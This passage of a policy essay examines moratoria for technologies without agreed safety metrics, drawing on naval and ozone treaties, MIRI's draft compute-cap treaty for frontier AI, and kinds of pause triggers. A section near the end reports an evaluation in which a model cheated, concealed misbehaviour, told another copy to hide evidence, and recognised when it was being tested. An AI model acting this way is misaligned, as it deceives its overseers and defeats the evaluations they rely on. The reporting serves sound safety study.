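# Binding pause commitments for technologies without agreed safety metrics

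## What a binding pause commitment contains and where measurement enters

A binding pause commitment is a promise by states, companies or researchers to suspend a defined activity for a set time or until a stated condition is met, backed by something stronger than goodwill. Lawyers usually call such a pause a moratorium. Governments have paused commercial whaling, nuclear tests and the dumping of radioactive waste at sea, and biologists have paused some of their own experiments.

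When a pause is motivated by danger, people expect it to end once the activity is safe. To decide when that is, they need a safety metric, a measure all the parties accept of whether the activity's risk is low enough to allow it. Many contested technologies have none. Experts may disagree about what to count, how to count it, or what number would be good enough. A pause is still possible without a safety metric, but the lack of one weakens some parts of the pause far more than others. Checking that an activity would be safe to restart requires a different, and usually much harder, measurement than checking that it has stopped.

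### Scope, actors and termination conditions

*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) is one of the few systematic comparisons of past moratoria. Herzog and Parson wanted to judge proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale modification of the climate to counter warming. They found no earlier study that drew on more than two cases, so they assembled twelve, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology. They included only pauses that took effect, formally or in practice. The set is therefore good evidence of how pauses behave once they exist, but not of why other proposals failed.

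They define a moratorium as "a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity". The word goes back to Roman law, where an imperial edict could give debtors more time to pay. Unlike a ban, a moratorium leaves the question open. Afterwards, the authorities may forbid the activity permanently or let it resume, with or without controls.

A moratorium has to define its scope, its actors and its termination conditions. The scope is the set of activities that stop. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a climate-engineering moratorium. All of them covered large-scale deployment, the strictest also covered the smallest outdoor experiments, and a few could be read broadly enough to cover computer modelling. The actors are those who adopt the moratorium and those who have to obey it. They may be the same people, as when a group of researchers restrains itself, or different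 people, as when a government restrains researchers.

Termination conditions state when the pause ends. They can name a date ("after 10 years"), an event (warming beyond 2.5 degrees), a decision procedure (a majority vote at an annual meeting), or a mixture. A date can be checked against a calendar, but an event requires an instrument and agreement on how to read it. A vote requires no instrument, but it moves the argument about safety to the meeting. The termination conditions in the climate-engineering proposals look weak. They included public confidence, agreement on governance and adequate limits on greenhouse-gas emissions, none of which has an obvious test, and one campaign group used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably.

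Parties often promise to do other things while a pause lasts, such as research, and Herzog and Parson treat those promises as separate from the moratorium itself. But when a technology has no safety metric, ending the pause depends on someone producing a metric or a substitute in the meantime, and their definition leaves that work out. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for several years while denying that it had a moratorium, and Herzog and Parson give that denial as one reason the pause did nothing to clarify the risks.

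### Pauses, freezes, phase-outs and bans

People tend to confuse four instruments in public debate. A pause stops an activity but leaves open whether to resume it later. A freeze holds something at its present level, so a country with a hundred missiles keeps them but builds no more. A phase-out reduces an existing activity or capability to zero on a schedule. A permanent ban stops an activity with no plan to resume it.

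Freezes, phase-outs, bans and pauses require different measurements. For a freeze, the parties must agree on a baseline, meaning how much each of them had on the starting day. A phase-out needs the baseline and a new measurement at every step. A ban needs a way to catch violators but no definition of "safe", since nobody plans to lift it. Only a pause is designed to let the activity resume, so it is affected most when the parties cannot say what would count as safe.

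A pause can become a ban. The moratorium on dumping radioactive waste became a full prohibition, and opponents of an activity sometimes support a pause because they hope it will work as a ban. A pause also works as a ban if nobody can meet its conditions for resumption, whether or not the drafters intended that.

### Starting, checking and ending

Measurement can enter a pause at three points. A conditional pause, unlike one that begins on signature, needs a *trigger*, the event or reading that brings it into effect. Every pause needs a *compliance measure*, which shows whether the parties have stopped what they promised to stop. Unless it expires on a set date, a pause also needs a *resumption condition*, which specifies what must be true, or who must decide, before the activity restarts.

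Countries can verify that everyone is complying with a pause and still be unable to agree on when it should end. In an invented case, three neighbouring countries agree to stop drilling geothermal wells deeper than five kilometres, after a tremor that some geologists blame on a well. The agreement runs "until deep drilling is shown to be safe". Deep rigs are forty metres high, so each country can check for the others' rigs in satellite pictures, and for ten years there are none. In the tenth year, one country's geologists produce a model of the local faults and calculate that drilling would cause a damaging earthquake once in ten thousand years. The second country's geologists reject the model because it can't be tested against a working deep well while the pause lasts. The third country accepts the model but thinks once in ten thousand years is too often.

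These countries disagree about a method and about how much risk to tolerate, so more satellites would not help them. The pause itself has cut off the data that might have narrowed the disagreement about method. What happens next depends on the default rule, which applies if the parties reach no decision. Without an agreed metric, a rule that continues the pause favours those who never wanted drilling, while one that lets it lapse favours the drillers.

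The trigger would have been easier to write, because people will accept rougher evidence for stopping than for starting again. The three countries could have agreed in advance to stop all deep drilling after any tremor above magnitude 3 within twenty kilometres of a deep well. This rule is a crude proxy that could raise false alarms or miss real dangers, but a missed danger could destroy a town, whereas a false alarm would delay drilling for some time.

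Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reaches a similar view by asking how states might one day relax a cap on the computation used to train AI models. The methods for verifying the cap might not overlap much with those for verifying that it is time to lift it. Finke also expects that the more closely a condition for lifting the cap tracks the real risk, the harder it will usually be to tell whether anyone has met it. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. This evidence is limited because several of those treaties are prohibitions that their drafters never meant to lift, but it does leave anyone drafting a resumption condition for a dangerous technology with few models to copy.

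### What a safety metric can settle

Whether a metric would help depends on why the parties paused. Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose into three ideal types, which real cases only approximate.

*Risk-management moratoria* suspend an activity that might do serious and poorly understood harm, so that people have time to study the risk and build controls. Their supporters believe that existing controls are inadequate and that continuing makes the risk worse, usually because the activity is growing fast. One laboratory stopping alone changes little under those conditions, which is the argument for stopping together. The scope must be defined carefully so that it stops the dangerous work but allows research into how dangerous that work is. This was fairly easy for the biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, because their main fear was that organisms would escape,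 and they could study containment without running the suspended experiments. People in the field often support this type of pause, some because they are concerned about the risk and some because they want to avoid harsher rules from outside.

*Principled-conflict moratoria* arise where at least some opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences. They would prefer a ban but lack the votes, so they settle for a pause. Evidence of safety does not address their objection. The scientific committee of the whaling commission has reported repeatedly that hunters could take some species without risking extinction, but the two sides have not moved closer to agreement. Herzog and Parson suspect that the reports may even have made the conflict worse.

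*Bargaining moratoria* suspend tempting acts that could wreck a negotiation, such as testing a bomb during talks on a test ban or building a new Antarctic base to strengthen a territorial claim. The parties already understand their interests well enough, but each wants assurance that the others are also refraining from such acts. The pause has served its purpose when they reach a deal.

A safety metric can settle the open question only in the risk-management type, where that question is about harm. Opponents on principle ask whether the act is wrong, and bargainers ask what each side will get. Herzog and Parson classify just two of the twelve cases, recombinant DNA and research on modified viruses, as purely risk management. Four are pure bargaining, one is pure principled conflict and the remaining five are mixtures, so even a perfect metric would have resolved rather few of them.

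Coalitions of principled opponents and people who worry about risk cause the most trouble in practice. Principled opponents recruit these allies because they need them to win a pause at all, and often adopt the language of risk themselves. Very cautious people can be impossible to tell apart from principled opponents, since no assessment removes all uncertainty. A designer would do well to ask each party early what evidence, if any, would change its mind.

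Herzog and Parson also describe a worry that fits none of their types. Some critics of climate engineering fear the technology itself less than they fear bad decisions by future governments, such as deploying it in a panic or using it against a neighbour's interests. Tests of the technology's physical properties cannot measure that risk. Herzog and Parson call their scheme a preliminary step. It rests on twelve cases, which two people sorted by the participants' purposes, and participants sometimes disguised those purposes or disagreed about them. The distinction between factual and other disputes seems more reliable than the classification of any one case.

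### Three meanings of "binding"

People who argue over whether a pause is binding often mean different things by the word. One meaning is *legal obligation*, where a treaty, statute or contract creates a duty and breaking it is unlawful even if the offender goes unpunished. The law may also restrict withdrawal. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

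Another meaning of "binding" is that a breach has *consequences*, such as sanctions, lost funding, lost trade or a damaged reputation. These can exist without a legal duty. When Herzog and Parson wrote in 2016, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was still observing its moratorium on tests, although the treaty banning all such tests had not entered into force. The consequences can also be minor where the legal duty is firm. Finke assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that the value of a reputation depends on future gains from trade, which are uncertain.

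The strictest meaning of "binding" is *inability to breach*. This can be physical, as in proposals for signatories to jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke hopes for this but does not assume it will exist. The inability can also be institutional, where work needs a licence or grant and the only body that could give one refuses. Institutional inability is incomplete whenever money or permission is available from another source.

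Which of these is available depends partly on who adopts the pause. A group that restrains itself often has little beyond persuasion to hold its members, while an outside authority may be able to use law and money. Legal duties and penalties also depend heavily on the compliance measure, because somebody has to detect and prove a breach before it can have consequences. None of the three requires a safety metric, so parties can bind themselves tightly to a pause without defining what would end it. The tighter the bond, the more that omission will worry them. Finke expects states to want a plausible way out in case their view of the risks changes, and thinks a violation is more likely if they lack one.

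### AI in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading developers published proposals for slowing or limiting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for laws to slow it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed letting regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, but gave no values for the thresholds, and he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. One of those measures, UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported, was to delay training its next model until January, and longer if the company was not satisfied with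 its progress on safety, a condition that includes no metric. The rival proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Perplexity might serve as a trigger, but because it measures capability, it cannot show that safeguards are good enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as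 soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown, arguing that making the risk very small will take many years and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long.

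## Defining what must stop or be phased out

The drafters of a pause have to define what stops before anyone can check it or argue about ending it. When nobody can measure the danger, they usually limit a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to accompany the danger. The three countries in the drilling example feared earthquakes, but their agreement limited the depth of wells.

A good proxy tracks the danger, can be observed by other parties (or at least well enough to catch a large lie), and is set so that engineers can't easily stay within the limit and still produce the same danger. Well depth is reasonably easy to observe but does badly on the other two criteria. A shallow well beside a fault may be more dangerous than a deep one far from any fault, and a company could stay within a depth limit by drilling twenty wells to 4.9 kilometres and pumping them harder.

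Drafters can avoid numerical limits by banning whatever serves a forbidden purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, but compliance is then harder to verify. Numerical limits are easier to check, but builders adapt to them and new technology makes them outdated, as happened with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. Their governments worried about the cost of the race and the war it might lead to, but nobody could measure the chance of war. The treaty they signed with France and Italy on 6 February 1922 instead limited the number of ships, their tonnage and the calibre of their guns.

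The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), the official British text published by His Majesty's Stationery Office, committed the five powers to abandon their building programmes for capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. They could build only replacements for old ships and, with a few exceptions, could start none until ten years after 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. This pause, which had a set end date, was known as the "battleship holiday". The banned act was laying a keel, a sensible choice because it happens on a known day, in a shipyard full of workers, and years before the ship can fight.

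The exceptions came out of bargaining over ships that were nearly finished. In the compromise described by the naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu*, the United States completed two ships that were already more than 90 per cent built, and Britain, which had no battleships under construction, could build two new ones. In return, more of the older ships were scrapped. France and Italy could also start new ships in 1927 and 1929.

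The treaty names the ships that each navy kept and those it gave up. The scrapping lists include thirteen unfinished American ships, six unfinished Japanese ships, and eight that Japan had planned but not begun, four of them 47,500-tonne battleships with 18-inch guns. The treaty also defined scrapping. Within six months of the treaty's taking effect, a navy had to remove or destroy a condemned ship's guns, ammunition, range-finders and radio, and either its armour or its engines. Within eighteen months, it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. The American navy sank the unfinished *Washington* in November 1924.

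The limits on what remained, and on anything built later, were as follows.

| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Other warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ship | 35,000 tons | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two | 10,000 tons |
| Largest gun | 16 inches | 8 inches | 8 inches |
| United States and British Empire, total | 525,000 tons each | 135,000 tons each | no limit |
| Japan, total | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons | no limit |
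| France and Italy, total | 175,000 tons each | 60,000 tons each | no limit |

The five navies measured ships by different national systems, so the treaty created a common unit, *standard displacement*, to make their tonnages comparable. The American printing of the treaty, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, defines it as the weight of water displaced by a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", with ammunition, provisions and fresh water but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel mattered to navies that had to cross the Pacific, since otherwise every extra ton of fuel would have left them a ton less for armour or guns. Ships already afloat kept their old national ratings, so for years the fleet totals mixed the new unit with several old ones.

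There were no inspectors, but each power had to tell the others promptly when it laid down a replacement ship and give its standard displacement, length, beam and draught. Those dimensions allowed a rough check. Suppose a ship is 200 metres long and 32 metres wide and sits 9 metres deep. A box of that size holds 57,600 cubic metres. If the underwater hull fills 60 per cent of the box, it displaces 34,560 cubic metres of sea water, weighing about 35,400 tonnes, just inside the limit of 35,560 tonnes. If it fills 65 per cent, the ship weighs about 38,400 tonnes and is over the limit. A foreign naval attaché could catch a ship that was 50 per cent over the limit, but probably not one that was 5 per cent over.

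The drafters foresaw some kinds of evasion, so no party could build an oversized warship for a foreign navy, hand over its own warships to one, or prepare merchant ships for guns in peacetime beyond stiffening their decks. They did not foresee everything, and builders designed ships right up to the limits. Britain's two new battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, carried all their main guns ahead of the bridge, which shortened the stretch of hull that needed thick armour and kept the ships slightly under 35,000 tons. That design was legitimate, and is roughly what a weight limit should produce.

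Cruisers were a bigger problem because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited their size but not their number. All five navies were soon building cruisers close to the treaty's limits, at about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser limits, and Britain, the United States and Japan did not cap their cruiser fleets until the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

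Countries also exploited the treaties' definitions and exceptions. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it from counting against the country's carrier tonnage. The 1930 treaty closed that gap by counting carriers of any size. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which the navy converted from two of the condemned battlecruisers, displaced about 36,000 tons. The Americans justified exceeding the 33,000-ton limit by claiming another 3,000 tons under a clause for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers simply broke the 10,000-ton limit, by around a thousand tons or more, while their governments declared them compliant.

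The powers extended the holiday in the 1930 treaty, which appears in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, by agreeing not to use their right to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. The Washington treaty would have continued past 31 December 1936, but one party used the withdrawal clause, which let any party end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice.

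In the last days of 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited its tonnage to three-fifths of the American and British totals. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate in 1922, Katō Tomosaburō, had accepted that ratio because the treaty also shrank the American fleet. By 1934 his successors wanted parity. The treaty lapsed on the earliest date it could, and in November 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

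A successor treaty of 1936, which Japan and Italy did not sign, kept much the same definition of standard displacement, as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the treaty also barred the parties from laying down any capital ship with main guns under 10 inches before 1943, or any in the main category under 17,500 tons, which ruled out hybrids between a cruiser and a battleship.

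Tonnage under the Washington Naval Treaty was easy to observe and only partly resistant to evasion, and it was a weaker measure of danger. The powers classed their existing aircraft carriers as "experimental" and could replace them at any age, yet within twenty years carriers mattered more at sea than battleships. The only scheduled review of technical change was a conference eight years after the treaty took effect. A limit on ships also could not address Japan's reasons for wanting more of them.

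### The Montreal Protocol

The naval treaty counted every ton of battleship equally, however dangerous the ship. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet light. Its negotiators could account for differences in harm because scientists had estimated how much damage a tonne of each chemical did. The main chemicals in 1987 were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers.

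Each chemical has an *ozone-depletion potential*, the amount of ozone that one tonne destroys compared with one tonne of CFC-11. An annex to the protocol gives CFC-12 a value of 1.0, CFC-113 a value of 0.8 and halon-1301 a value of 10. The limits apply to quantities multiplied by these values and added up within a group of chemicals. If a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in a year, its total is

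1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400 weighted tonnes.

A 50 per cent cut leaves the country with 700 weighted tonnes. It can make 700 tonnes of CFC-12 and stop making CFC-113, or keep all 500 tonnes of CFC-113 and make only 300 tonnes of CFC-12. If the weights are right, both options do the same damage to the ozone layer, so the other parties have no reason to care which the country chooses. Switching to another chemical in the group no longer gets around the limit, because that chemical counts towards the same total. Halons have their own group, so a producer cannot offset extra halon by making less CFC.

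The parties also count consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't meet its target by closing its factories and buying the same chemicals abroad.

The Montreal Protocol's 1987 controls were modest. Industrial countries were to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level, then cut them by 20 per cent and, by the end of the 1990s, by half. Halons faced only a freeze. The parties also agreed to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, using reports from expert panels. By 1990 the evidence linking these chemicals to the ozone hole over Antarctica was much stronger, and it was clear that halving production would not be enough. In London that year, the parties agreed to end CFCs and halons by 2000, with some exceptions. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the dates forward to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons. Developing countries had later deadlines throughout.

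The parties could move this quickly because tightening the limits on a listed chemical did not require a new treaty. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority representing enough of the world's consumption could adopt the change, which then bound every party. Adding a new chemical was slower because each state had to ratify the amendment.

The Montreal Protocol's weights for ozone depletion were estimates, and the annex provided for revising them. Even a well-founded metric can push an industry towards a harm it doesn't measure. The weights covered only ozone depletion, and many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which have practically no ozone-depletion potential but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties brought hydrofluorocarbons under the protocol in 2016, with separate weights based on warming.

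The parties had an easier task than anyone drafting a pause, for two reasons. The chemicals caused harm through a single known mechanism, so a laboratory could compare one with another. The schedule also ended at zero, apart from exempted uses, so nobody had to agree on a safe amount or a condition for starting again.

### The compute cap in MIRI's draft treaty

Nobody has weights for converting an AI model's size or training method into expected harm. The most detailed draft treaty for halting frontier AI therefore returns to a measure of quantity, something like tonnage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains this draft and proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards AI far beyond human ability. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research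 Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so another clause has the parties assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. The definition therefore relies mainly on those limits, which are counted in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), the individual sums and multiplications that a computer performs. Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it does better on its training data. The compute used for training is the total number of operations this takes.

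The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who see the code and data and allow only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² need no approval. A separate threshold of 10²³ applies to *post-training*, the further training of an existing model. The draft includes this threshold because 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the parameters of many of them, so a treaty could not recall them, but it could limit how much anyone improved them.

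Running an existing model remains legal, with monitoring of the larger clusters of chips. The coalition's technical body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical systems or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objects.

As with displacement, the unit has to be hard to manipulate. Computers can work with numbers of different precision, and an operation on 8-bit numbers takes less hardware than one on 16-bit numbers. If the treaty counted only in 16-bit equivalents, a company could use 8-bit numbers and report half as many operations. Scher and colleagues require the higher of the raw count and the 16-bit equivalent. Their definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training.

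They would rather have limited what models can do, but they chose compute because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" a new model's abilities before training. Under a capability limit, a company would learn that it had broken the treaty only after building the model the treaty was meant to prevent. Developers can, by contrast, estimate a training run's FLOP in advance. Large runs are also conspicuous because they need expensive, specialised chips, although checking them is a separate subject. The draft lets anyone run at most sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites. Together, these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

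The draft's numbers are admittedly guesses. Nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, so the drafters set the ban slightly below the models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. They cite two precedents for setting a limit below what parties already had: the Washington treaty and START, the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals. They also cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for using a number at all. The test cap is only a partial parallel, because an explosion's yield directly measures its destructive power, while training compute is one of several things that make a model capable.

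Another weakness is that the training total excludes compute spent after training, and some newer models gain ability by working longer on each question. Scher and colleagues mention this as an early sign that the link between training compute and capability may be weakening. In 2025 they judged that running existing models did not yet do much to advance superintelligence, and they warned that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. Models have advanced since then, so anyone adopting the draft needs to reassess that judgement first.

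### How a fixed cap loosens

The most predictable problem with a compute cap is that researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. Finke points out that a cap, even one set below what developers commonly use, will not pause AI by itself, because better data and algorithms continue to improve the models trained within it.

If algorithms become *r* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap achieves what would have taken *r*ᵗ times the cap when the treaty began. Scher and colleagues use a rate of three times a year. At that rate, the multiplier after three years is 3³ = 27, so a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what would have taken 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP at the start. At six times a year, the multiplier after three years is 216.

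| Gain in efficiency each year | What a 10²⁴ run matches after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.8×10²⁴ | 3.2×10²⁴ | 5.8×10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3×10²⁴ | 9×10²⁴ | 2.7×10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 6×10²⁴ | 3.6×10²⁵ | 2.2×10²⁶ |

For comparison, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. A cap that began below the frontier would allow an equivalent model within about two to three years at either of the faster rates.

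To remain as strict under threefold annual progress, the cap would have to fall to about 3.7×10²² FLOP after three years. After a little more than four years it would reach 10²² FLOP, which is the monitoring threshold and the amount of computation those sixteen unmonitored chips can do in a week. With sixfold annual progress, it would reach that level in about two and a half years. There would then be no middle band of supervised training, and the treaty would have to restrict machines it had deliberately left unmonitored. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those or should want to.

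These rates are uncertain. The figure of three comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. Their 95 per cent range was five to fourteen months, equivalent to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Six times a year is slightly beyond the fast end of that range, so it is a pessimistic case. Over three years, the difference between 1.8 and 6 compounds to a factor of nearly 40, so a treaty designed around the middle figure could be badly wrong in either direction.

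The average rate also hides jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The parties would have time to notice and respond to steady erosion of the cap, but a jump might leave them almost none. A method that did not rely on heavy computation at all would make the cap irrelevant. Progress could also slow during a pause, because the historical rate comes from a period when researchers published freely and tested their ideas on ever larger clusters, and a pause would remove some of those conditions. Nobody has measured how large the slowdown would be.

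One of the draft's two responses to this drift is to lower the cap. The technical body would test models from the supervised band to see what a given amount of compute could now produce, then propose new thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto. Without their agreement, the old threshold would therefore stay in force even as it loosened. Under the Montreal Protocol, no single country could block a tighter limit. MIRI also describes a review conference every three years, compared with every eight under the naval treaty, but if the cap loosened threefold each year, it would loosen 27-fold between conferences if left unchanged.

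The other reply is to slow the drift by restricting research. The draft forbids or controls research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, and better AI chips and ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is unavoidable here because capability comes from both computing power and algorithms, and limiting only one would let capability grow through the other.

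That argument is persuasive if one accepts the aim of stopping capability from growing, but the treaty loses much of what made compute attractive. The restricted category covers methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computation required, and the draft quantifies neither phrase. A technique for training a medical model more cheaply might work just as well on a general one, and its inventor may not know until someone tries. The draft gives these decisions to a research-controls division with a representative from every party, which can change the boundary as the field changes, subject to the same two vetoes.

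## Choosing what starts the pause

A compute cap like MIRI's applies from the day the treaty enters into force. Nobody has to show first that AI has become dangerous, just as nobody had to show in 1922 that another battleship would cause a war. The parties argue about the danger while they negotiate, but by signing they agree to stop even if they still disagree about it.

A conditional pause postpones that argument. The parties continue the activity and promise to stop if a trigger shows that the danger has grown. This is easier to sign because nobody gives up anything yet, and it avoids stopping work that turns out to be harmless. But the parties then have to settle the argument at a bad time, because the party closest to the threshold has the most to lose by stopping and usually has the best data on whether it has crossed.

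A missing safety metric weakens a conditional pause far more than a dated one, because a dated pause stops the activity even if the parties disagree about the danger. Under a conditional pause, the activity normally continues while they disagree about whether the trigger has been met, so a party that wants to carry on only has to keep the dispute going.

Pauses that start on a fixed date have a different weakness, because the date may come years before the danger or after it, and the parties accept all the losses from pausing based on a forecast. AI companies have generally preferred pauses triggered by conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, found that company policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic has since withdrawn its pledge to pause.

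Some promises leave the condition undefined. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". Until somebody defines "safely", OpenAI alone decides what this promise requires.

### Four kinds of trigger

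The simplest trigger to describe is a *measured capability*, where developers stop when a model passes an agreed score on an agreed test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one on 22 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The scores he published are logarithms of perplexity, which fall as a model gets better at predicting text. The older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 0.99 and 0.91. OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8, and it expects more between 0.68 and 0.70.

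If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations. A model at 0.76, which began to solve open mathematics problems for OpenAI, was choosing among about 2.1. The two models' scores differ by only 0.23, so a trigger on this scale would have to be accurate to a few hundredths. Differences between laboratories in training data or evaluation datasets could move a score by that much. Pachocki concedes that a model can become more capable by reasoning step by step without its perplexity falling, so a developer could keep improving its models without setting off the trigger.

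A pause triggered by an *incident* requires no test, since something has already gone wrong. But the pause comes after the harm or near miss, and the parties still have to agree on which incidents count. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem of definition in its comments on a proposed American framework for frontier AI that uses the phrase "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law on reporting cyber attacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

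Relying on an *evaluator's judgment* lets someone weigh evidence that no single score captures. The evaluator needs enough access to form a judgment and enough power to act on it. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate frontier models before release. But it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would only delay releases.

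The remaining trigger is *failure to rule a danger out*, which stops work unless someone can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This reverses the burden of proof. A noisy or broken test would set off this trigger but not a capability trigger, which would let work continue. That is an advantage in a field with poor tests, but it also means more false alarms. If the tests become so poor that they can't rule out the danger in any new model, the trigger works much like a dated pause that began the day they stopped working.

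### Why AI has no agreed safety metric

Most tests of AI models measure what a model can do. Safety also depends on what the model tends to do, what its developers let it access, and who is using it. A weaker model with access to a hospital's network could do more harm than a highly capable one in a sealed laboratory.

Researchers can look for bad tendencies directly, but the results are hard to interpret. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed these incidents, because a company that notices overt misbehaviour would probably notice worse. METR said a future model that misbehaved much less could concern it more, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.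 Fewer observed incidents could therefore mean that a model is safer or that it hides misbehaviour better. METR added that a traditional evaluation before release can't determine which, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Models may also recognise tests. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only in the test. OpenAI has since recommended that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such a level would be a trigger based on the quality of the test, which is sensible if other triggers depend on that test.

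Results also depend on the set-up. METR thinks the wording of a task, and the prompts in the software that connects a model to its tools, can change how often the model cheats, so two laboratories could honestly test the same model and report different numbers.

A test can also *saturate*, meaning that models solve nearly all of its tasks and it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Testers can write harder tasks, but if a task takes a skilled person several weeks, someone has to do that work to provide a human comparison. A treaty that names one test may remain in force for many years after the test stops being useful.

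### One model and three time horizons

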